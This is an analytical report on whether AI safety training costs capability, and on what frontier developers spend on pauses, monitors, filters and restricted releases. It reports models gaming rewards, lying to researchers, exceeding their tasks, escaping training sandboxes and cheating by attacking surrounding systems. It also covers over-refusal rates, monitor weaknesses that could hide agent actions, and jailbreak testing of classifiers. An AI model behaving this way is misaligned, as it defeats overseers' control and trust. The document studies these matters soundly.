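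Safety training with a penalty for moving away from the original weights reduced unsafe responses on 200 harmful test requests from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or one fewer problem solved. Without the penalty, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, which could be due to chance, and the model solved three fewer problems. In this case, training with the penalty was better for both safety and mathematics.

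After training with a more common reinforcement-learning method, the model solved ten fewer problems, and its rate of unsafe responses was almost unchanged at 15.2%. That doesn't prove the method is worse, because it used different training requests and a different computing budget. But like the LIMO32B result, it shows that a developer can lose performance without gaining safety, so a drop in scores after safety training is a poor measure of how much performance a developer must give up to make a model safer.

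The evidence for the gentler method is limited. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, checked some earlier trial runs on the same test requests, and used the same AI model as judge in training and testing. They also did not adequately test for over-refusal.

### A gain from training good conduct

An OpenAI study with a better control found the opposite. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One copy received only standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks.

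In one of these conversations, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visitor who arrives in 50 minutes. The model earns credit for finding a low-risk way to do this, or for updating only a few robots and keeping a way to undo the change.

The second copy did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, by an average of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the losses were statistically significant. On capabilities, Jagadeesh and colleagues report the following:

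| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait data | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

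The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant. The other two gains could be due to chance, and their intervals include a small loss. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training must make a model less capable.

The reason for the capability gains is unclear. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a third copy on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten tests of alignment, health and mental health, whereas the copy with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. So the rewards, not just the new conversations, made the model safer. The comparison did not cover science or programming, so it doesn't show whether the rewards or the conversations made the model more capable.

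In everyday conversations, trait training raised the share of requests that the model refused from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the additional refusals may have been appropriate, but a customer would notice several inappropriate ones, and they would not show up in any of the four capability tests. Refusals do not explain the safety gains, because the copy with trait training was still better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both copies had answered.

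The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 16 tests based on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained copy did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, well under half the average across all tests. Artificial tests may therefore exaggerate the improvement users would see.

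Training a model in one kind of safety may also improve others. In a further run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether it cheats at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Rewarding honest medical advice thus seems to make a model somewhat more honest about code. It remains unclear whether it would also make a far more capable system safe to leave unsupervised.

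Jagadeesh and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained their models so differently that their results don't really conflict. In the first study, OpenAI rewarded careful, useful answers, mixed this with 19 times as much ordinary training, and did so while the model was still learning other skills. Huang and colleagues trained only on refusals, after the model had finished learning to reason. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's point about practices that do badly on their own.

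The trait data made up only 5% of the training mix. The gains might not continue at 20% or 50%, where the new conversations would displace much more training in mathematics and programming.

### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric theory in which safety training can either reduce or increase a model's capabilities. While a language model processes text, its internal state is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The theory assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes it more capable. Training can move the point at most a distance B, because developers usually penalise large changes to the model.

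The result then depends on the angle α between the two directions. If capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose that B is 10 and the angle is 120°, so the directions partly oppose each other. The cosine is then −0.5 and the sine is about 0.87. If the developer accepts no loss of capability, ΔC is zero and the most safety it can get is 0.87 × 10, or about 8.7 units. If it moves the model straight in the safety direction instead, it gets the full 10 units of safety, but gaining the last 1.3 units means losing 5 units of capability.

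At 60°, moving straight towards safety raises capability by 5 units. The table gives the results for other angles:

| Angle | Change in capability when safety is highest | Most safety with capability unchanged | Tax rate (cos² α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | +10 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +5 | 8.7 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 120° | −5 | 8.7 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −10 | 0 | 1 |

Young describes an angle of 0° as an unavoidable tradeoff, but this does not fit the formula. At 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The full tradeoff is at 180°. In both cases, the developer cannot change safety without also changing capability.

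The paper's tax rate is the square of the cosine, so it loses the cosine's sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, although safety training helps capability at 60° and harms it at 120°. Predicting whether safety will slow a developer therefore requires the cosine itself.

The theory also predicts that part of the tax rate falls as models grow. This part comes from accidental overlap between safety and other abilities, which occurs because a model with a limited number of dimensions has to pack unrelated features close together. On average, it equals the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such abilities, it would be 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000.

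The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves and remains however large the model becomes. Young gives the example of advanced chemistry, where legitimate work may require the same knowledge as making a dangerous compound. Larger models might therefore become more honest without losing capability, but still lose some when trained to withhold dangerous chemistry.

This fits the early finding that safety training made small models less capable, but it doesn't explain why the training made large models more capable. The tax rate is a squared number, so it can shrink to zero but cannot become negative, as a gain would require.

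Young reports no experiments and points out that many similar theories would fit the existing results equally well. The theory also assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction, or a few, and that training changes the model only slightly. It is attractive mainly because researchers could test it by measuring the angles before training, predicting which abilities will suffer, and checking those predictions afterward.

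### When capability training weakens safety

Training for capability can also make a model less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Two other reasoning models made from the same chat model gave harmful answers 50.7% and 29.5% of the time. Much of the later safety training therefore repaired damage from the reasoning training.

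The apparent tradeoff between safety and capability depends on which model is the baseline. Compared with the reasoning model, the model trained on SafeChain is 7.1 points less accurate, so safety training appears to reduce capability. Compared with the original chat model, it is 15.6 points more accurate, but its rate of harmful answers is 14.1 points higher, so reasoning training and SafeChain together appear to increase capability and reduce safety.

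Reasoning can have this effect even without any difference in training. Qwen3 is a family of open models with a switch for written reasoning, so researchers can test exactly the same weights both ways. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with reasoning switched on at all four sizes they tested:

| Size (billions of parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
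| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance.

A comparison of 32 open models seems at first to contradict this. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that the three safest were all reasoning models: two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and one Qwen3-Next model. They take this as evidence that reasoning and self-reflection make models safer.

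The ranking alone cannot support that conclusion, since it compares finished products from companies that put very different amounts of work into safety. When Li and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, the results were mixed. On one set of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe responses across four models rose from 9.3% without reasoning to 16.3% with it, though one of the four became safer. The average rose partly because models sometimes wrote something harmful in their reasoning before refusing. Under the most effective attacks, reasoning usually helped, apparently because it allowed a model to detect its own harmful behavior and stop.

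The ranking scores each model by its worst results under attack, which favours models that can recover in this way. Reasoning may therefore make a model somewhat less safe in ordinary use but more robust against a determined attacker, if its developer has also trained it to be safe.

Li and colleagues also found that models generally became less safe when developers trained them to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. In the most extreme case, the success rate of one type of attack on a Llama model rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

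Training an already safe model on harmless material, such as mathematics tutoring, can weaken its safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can happen even if the changes to the weights start at right angles to the directions on which safety depends, because the path of training curves towards those directions.

Under the proof's assumptions, the drift towards the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time early in training, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Doubling the training time in this period therefore multiplies the drift by at least four and the damage by at least 16. This would explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. It would also make Young's angles less useful, because an angle measured at the start may change during training. But the proof applies only to models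 that meet its assumptions, one of which is that safety depends on a few very sensitive directions.

Capability training doesn't always leave a model less safe than it was at the start. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. On one test, 39.0% of the untuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 7.6% for the final reasoning version and 3.9% for the final chat version, both trained from that model. The reasoning and chat versions also had different training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

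Safety training is therefore recurring work for a developer in a race. A developer that updates its model every few months has to check after each update whether the safeguards still work, and repair them if they don't. Li and colleagues recommend making safety an explicit goal at every stage of training, which is close to what OpenAI did with its 5% of trait data. This approach may well take less work than repairing the model at the end, but none of these experiments compares the two on the same model.

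### What small open models can show about frontier systems

Most academic researchers work with small open models because they can download the weights and afford the training, so their results often come from systems far behind the frontier. For instance, the comparison of training methods by Janiak and colleagues appeared in March 2026 but uses LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023.

Such studies are useful for learning how safety training can damage a model. Anyone can repeat them, and outsiders can compare versions of the same model in ways that companies rarely allow with their own products. They are also relevant to the many businesses that adapt open models and could damage the safeguards without noticing.

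These results are a poor guide to how much capability safety training removes at the frontier. The early finding that it reduced the capabilities of small models but improved those of larger ones is a reason not to extrapolate from small models. Frontier developers also train differently. If a frontier developer saw its model lose 31 points of accuracy, it would change the training data and try again before releasing the model. The 31-point loss came from a crude method, and a competent developer should be able to keep the loss much smaller.

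Commercial systems show that a highly capable model can have a low rate of unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues measured between 2.5% and 5.5% unsafe answers from three large commercial models and more than 50% from two small reasoning models. But outsiders cannot see how capable the commercial models would have been without safety training, so these figures do not measure how much the training reduced capability either.

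That leaves the OpenAI study as the most relevant evidence. It has a proper control and uses a realistic training process, but OpenAI has an interest in showing that safety and capability go together. The study also relies partly on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The error bars in its main charts cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so some of the difference between the two copies could be due to chance in training. A replication by another developer would be very valuable.

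The best current guess is that a small amount of well-designed training in honesty, caution and similar everyday conduct reduces a frontier model's capability little or not at all, and may even increase it. There is much less evidence about training a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. The four capability tests in the OpenAI study include graduate-level biology and chemistry, but not the advanced work in virology or computer security where a cautious model would be most likely to refuse a legitimate expert. A developer could see no drop in scores on any of these tests and still lose those experts as customers.

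## What safety costs frontier developers in time, computing and restricted products

Training a model to behave well may reduce its capabilities little, if at all, but a developer also has to contain the model during training, monitor what it does and decide which of its abilities to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic described much of this work in 2026, after some of their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their accounts allow rough estimates of several of the costs, although nearly all the figures are the companies' own.

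### Pauses in training

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored restricted code execution, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release.

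OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during these pauses, so OpenAI could presumably use some of the idle chips and staff elsewhere. A two-week pause in one kind of training therefore need not delay all of the company's work by two weeks.

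A wider pause began on September 20, when OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains these models on stored copies of web pages, without internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. A model trained this way might handle live websites less well, and that loss of quality would last much longer than the pause.

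Anthropic paused less of its training, though over a longer part of the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, which are sets of tasks and methods for scoring them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes the pauses that followed the summer's incidents.

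| What stopped | For how long | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed by August 18 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | Longer than two weeks | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on October 1, without internet access |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | Ended after an overhaul |
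| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Weeks at most | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31, some still paused |

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the four months between the July incident and mid-November. The true delay could be longer, because some work took more time to meet the new security standards, or shorter, because other work continued during the pauses. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. A company may want to emphasise such setbacks to regulators and play them down to investors, so its wording is poor evidence of how large they were.

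In a race, a delay also matters only relative to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing parts of their work in August, so each probably lost less ground to the other, but both may still have lost ground to other developers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a three-lab race in which a year's lead raises a lab's chance of winning from one third to 55%. If every month changes the odds by the same proportion, a lab one month behind two level rivals has a chance of about 32%. If the prize were worth a trillion dollars, even this small drop of 1.6 percentage points would cost the lab $16 billion in expected winnings.

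### Delayed and cancelled releases

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time that a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on September 3. The length of the delay is unknown because the planned release date had been unclear.

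The company then cancelled its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Customers therefore got a better Astra between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on the planned release date in October.

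OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime, launching two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the cancellation became public. Anthropic also kept releasing models. At the end of August it was still citing Claude Fable 5 as an example of its safeguarded models, and by mid-November OpenAI was comparing its new model with Claude Fable 5.2.

That comparison gives no sign of a lasting loss of position. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5% higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. However, OpenAI chose which results to announce, and nobody can observe how far ahead it would have been without the pauses and the cancellation. It might have led by more, or it might have released a model that caused another incident and lost more time dealing with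 the consequences.

### Computing for filters and monitors

The best figures on computing come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation with a language model and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

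The first version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. With a fixed number of chips, Anthropic would therefore have been able to answer about 19% fewer requests. The filters also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), an increase Anthropic found was not statistically significant.

The successor needs far less computing, mainly because it doesn't run a computationally demanding filter on every conversation. A simple detector, or probe, reads the internal activity that the language model already produces while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computing. The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a more accurate filter, and the system combines both results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly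 1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the successor with the earlier design and with two intermediate steps:

| System | Computing relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier design, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
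| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then an accurate one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| The probe, then an accurate filter if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing is the most convincing result. Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measures it from the 2025 figure. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fall by only about a third, and both intermediate systems refuse fewer requests than the final one.

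The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier design is also less conclusive than it looks. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. It is more reassuring that they found no single method that worked on all eight target questions.

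The amount of computing a precaution needs can change quickly. Anthropic's filters first needed 50% more computing, when the company fixed a weakness in the original design, and then much less as engineers made them more efficient. An estimate of τ from 2025 would have been badly out of date a year later.

Monitoring a model for unauthorised actions seems to take more computing. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). The system starts with detectors that need little computing and sends possible problems to automated investigators that need more. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule this out within 30 minutes.

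Part of this overhead falls on research, because OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitored work takes up a quarter of a developer's computing, monitoring takes another 5%. Taking that 5% from capability research would add only about 0.6 months to the 18-month takeoff in the three-lab scenario. The overhead is noticeable but would seldom decide a race, and it may fall as engineers improve the system, as the overhead of Anthropic's filters did.

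Monitors work best when they can read a model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this kind of monitoring may stop working if developers change how they train models or make them larger. OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. For example, it could use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model may perform as well and be easier to monitor, but use more computing.

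A developer also incurs this tax if it declines to train on the model's reasoning, since such training might improve results while teaching the model to hide its intentions. Avoiding such training takes work. Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally included it, and part of its April overhaul was meant to prevent a recurrence.

### Products with some abilities held back

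A developer can also release a model on time but restrict what customers may do with it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at launch, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

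Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 has filters that block prohibited cyber activity, while selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

Such restrictions can replace a delay. To sell every customer the same version of Astra, OpenAI would have had to wait until the safeguards were good enough for unrestricted release, or accept a much greater risk of misuse. Instead, it held back one set of abilities and sold the rest in September. It lost some revenue from security specialists, at least temporarily, but no developer has published a figure that would let outsiders compare this loss with the cost of waiting.

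The restrictions also affect people who have nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task that another company's software started will stop. A business that relies on long unattended tasks might choose a rival's model for this reason. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions later.

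Some safeguards restrict suspicious users more than other users. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. If OpenAI identifies those accounts accurately, most customers are unaffected and the company loses few sales. Mistakes are most likely to hurt legitimate security researchers, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

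### Engineers moved from products to security

Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

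If the engineers spent an average of two to three months on this work, Anthropic gave up 25 to 38 engineer-years of product development. This estimate excludes the researchers' time and the value of the postponed features. It is rough because Anthropic did not publish how long each engineer spent on the work.

Much of this work also protected Anthropic's own business, for example by tightening access to customer data and model weights, so not all of the 150 engineers' work was a sacrifice for public safety. The reassignment began months before the summer's incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked tests run by outside organisations, and the incidents it disclosed in July happened during such tests.

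### When poor safety delays a product

OpenAI's cancelled release is the clearest sign that safety can save a developer time. The company said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Customers who leave an agent alone with company files depend heavily on both qualities, so the model had to be reliable before OpenAI could sell it. A better method for teaching models to stay within their instructions would probably have let OpenAI sell the model in October.

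After two incidents and two pauses, OpenAI might instead have feared lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation more than disappointed customers. In that case, the cancellation shows that the company expected to bear part of the harm from an accident, not that a model that kept within the scope of its task would have been a better product. Both motives probably contributed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised that the model produced documents and spreadsheets that followed the user's directions more closely, which suggests that it at least thought customers would pay for obedience.

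Anthropic's repairs to its training environments may also have improved both the product and its safety. During the freeze in April, the company found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Training on such tasks wastes computing on things the model shouldn't learn, and it can be dangerous. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments of this kind, the model attacked simulated computer systems to score better.

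Finding faults early can also save time. When a model starts to game its rewards, the developer has to discard roughly the training done between the start of the problem and its discovery. For Mythos Preview, that was three days of training. Anthropic had noticed the same tendency in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training, when a similar correction would have meant discarding much more. These examples don't prove that monitoring saves more time than it takes, because Anthropic has not published results for an otherwise identical model trained without it.

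OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the more capable model and solved some of the tasks without cheating. This shows that a developer doesn't always have to make a model less capable to make it better behaved. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster or slower OpenAI would have built Astra without the alignment work.

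### Using capable models to make safety cheaper

More capable models may reduce the burden of safety by doing some of the work. During the pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and the company fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, so other companies benefited too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

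Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses in the systems that contain them, and relies on automated review to check its training environments. If such work replaces months of human effort, a developer with more capable models than its rivals could find it easier to be safe.

However, the same progress makes containment harder, because an agent that can find unknown flaws can also use one to escape. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check the ones its automated tools had flagged, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. In September, Anthropic wrote that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their rewards become harder as models advance. Whether greater capability reduces the overall burden of safety depends on which of these effects grows faster, and the companies' accounts do not show which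 does.

Outside checks have been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A developer that overestimates how well its automated safety work performs would underestimate the resources that adequate safety requires.

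### What the companies' choices suggest

The safety promises that companies keep or abandon are some evidence of what they give up for safety. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

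This is very close to the reasoning in the simple race model. A company that expected safety work to speed it up would not worry about falling behind while doing it. Anthropic evidently thought that at least one kind of safety, an open-ended halt, could make it lose its position.

By the end of August, the company was calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It distinguished this from pacing within a single company, which it described as putting safety before speed when the two are in tension. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had also said that pacing development would make sense.

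Calls for coordination are weaker evidence of a tradeoff than the abandoned promise is. A leading company might welcome a rule that slowed everyone, since the rule would protect its lead. Even if safety did not slow developers at all, they could want a common rule to stop one another from free riding.

Later in the year, Anthropic paused some of its training after it had dropped its promise to do so, and OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals to agree. Both therefore judged that they could accept losing days or weeks, or that they had no choice after the incidents. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they do so voluntarily or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument alongside a warning that market pressure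 will help determine how long such efforts last.

The pauses are a limited test because in each case the developer knew roughly what it had to repair, such as a faulty sandbox or a missing monitor, and could expect to finish within weeks. The promise that Anthropic abandoned would have required it to stop for as long as its protections were inadequate, even if nobody knew how to improve them. Such an open-ended delay is much closer to the race Fudenberg and Koh analyse, in which developers can only wait for safety research to catch up. No leading developer has yet had to choose between a delay of that kind and its place in the race.

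## Military demand for reliable and controllable AI

Governments may have a stronger reason than companies to pay for safety, because an army that can't rely on its weapons may lose battles and kill its own soldiers. If so, states racing each other would want AI systems that work and obey, and making them reliable would help a state win. This is plausible for some kinds of safety, but a system that obeys its commander can still be very dangerous to everyone else.

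### The military case for safety

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18 for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A fast weapon that makes such mistakes does not help a commander. An unreliable system may also break down in combat, or open fire while its commander is trying to keep a crisis from becoming a war. Control is therefore part of military performance, and in the simple race model, τ would be negative for this kind of safety.

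The US government accepts at least part of this argument. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires four properties of all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt. The first two columns of the table paraphrase its definitions. The other columns give a likely military reason for each property and a danger that would remain.

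| Property | Definition | Why a commander wants it | What could still go wrong for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The weapon works and does not hit friendly forces | The intended effect may itself be harmful |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unplanned ones | An enemy will try to jam or deceive it | Outsiders may find it harder to stop |
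| Steerability | Its internal behaviour can be shaped to pursue given objectives | It follows orders | The objectives may be dangerous ones |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | A commander can stop it when it goes wrong | Somebody has to notice in time and want to stop it |

The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on these properties and requires standard methods for testing AI systems. Both measures suggest that the government sees safety as more than a source of delay.

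AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues more broadly that alignment could become a competitive advantage. It compares alignment to the design of the F-16, whose advocates wanted a light, agile fighter when many officers preferred heavier planes with more weapons. According to the essay, the design looked naïve but proved superior in combat, and air forces around the world adopted it. Its other example is precision-guided weapons, which began as very expensive prototypes and became affordable after sustained military research.

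These comparisons show that an unpopular design can be good, but lightness and agility are not precautions against accidents. The rest of the essay's evidence comes from ten papers on language models, none about weapons. Several concern models that check reasoning or correct mistakes, so they mostly support the value of everyday reliability. One describes a way to reduce the alignment tax, which isn't the same as a gain. AE Studio does alignment research and asks for more government support for it, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

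The Pentagon's difficulties with testing provide better evidence. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for improving weapons testing, partly to get weapons to troops faster (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). Poor testing can cause delays if it leaves a fault undetected until repairs are slow and expensive.

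Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 also requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The same guidance promotes AI as a way to produce software faster, so the Pentagon seems to regard checking as a condition of going faster, even though each check takes time.

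### A system that obeys can still be dangerous

Stafford and colleagues divide the dangers of military AI into three kinds, and reliability removes only the first. A system may malfunction, for instance by wrongly concluding that an attack is imminent and recommending a strike. Criminals or other states may steal it, which is easier with a cyberweapon than with a missile because a cyberweapon is just code. Or the system may work perfectly and give another state a reason to act rashly.

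Suppose a state builds a system that can find its rival's nuclear weapons. If the system is unreliable, the rival can be fairly confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, but if it is reliable, the rival may launch them in a crisis while it still can. Making the system more reliable therefore strengthens the state that owns it and also makes nuclear war more likely.

Stafford and colleagues accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may also reduce some shared risks. They expect tradeoffs to remain in other respects, and their argument requires only that such tradeoffs are common. The difference between everyday reliability and protection against catastrophe applies to military commanders as it does to customers.

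### Reasons to field a weapon too early

Commanders sometimes give up some control over even the most dangerous weapons so that their forces can act faster. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him in time. Stafford and colleagues recount that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". He kept the decision secret, so he probably meant it to help American forces fight an invasion rather than to deter one. The same choice between control and speed arises with AI.

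The US military is approaching that choice, as its revised targeting doctrine shows. The doctrine, which officials approved in April 2026 but did not make public, describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI does so while people monitor it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine cites the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI as reasons the military may need fully autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

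Armies also learn about rare faults much more slowly than companies do. If a weapon fails disastrously once in 1,000 uses, 100 trials will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and even 1,000 trials will miss it 37% of the time. A company whose chatbot has a million users a day would see a fault of the same frequency within minutes. In peacetime, an army that sincerely wants a reliable weapon may therefore be wrong about whether it has one. It would get feedback faster in a war, but only after it had started using the weapon.

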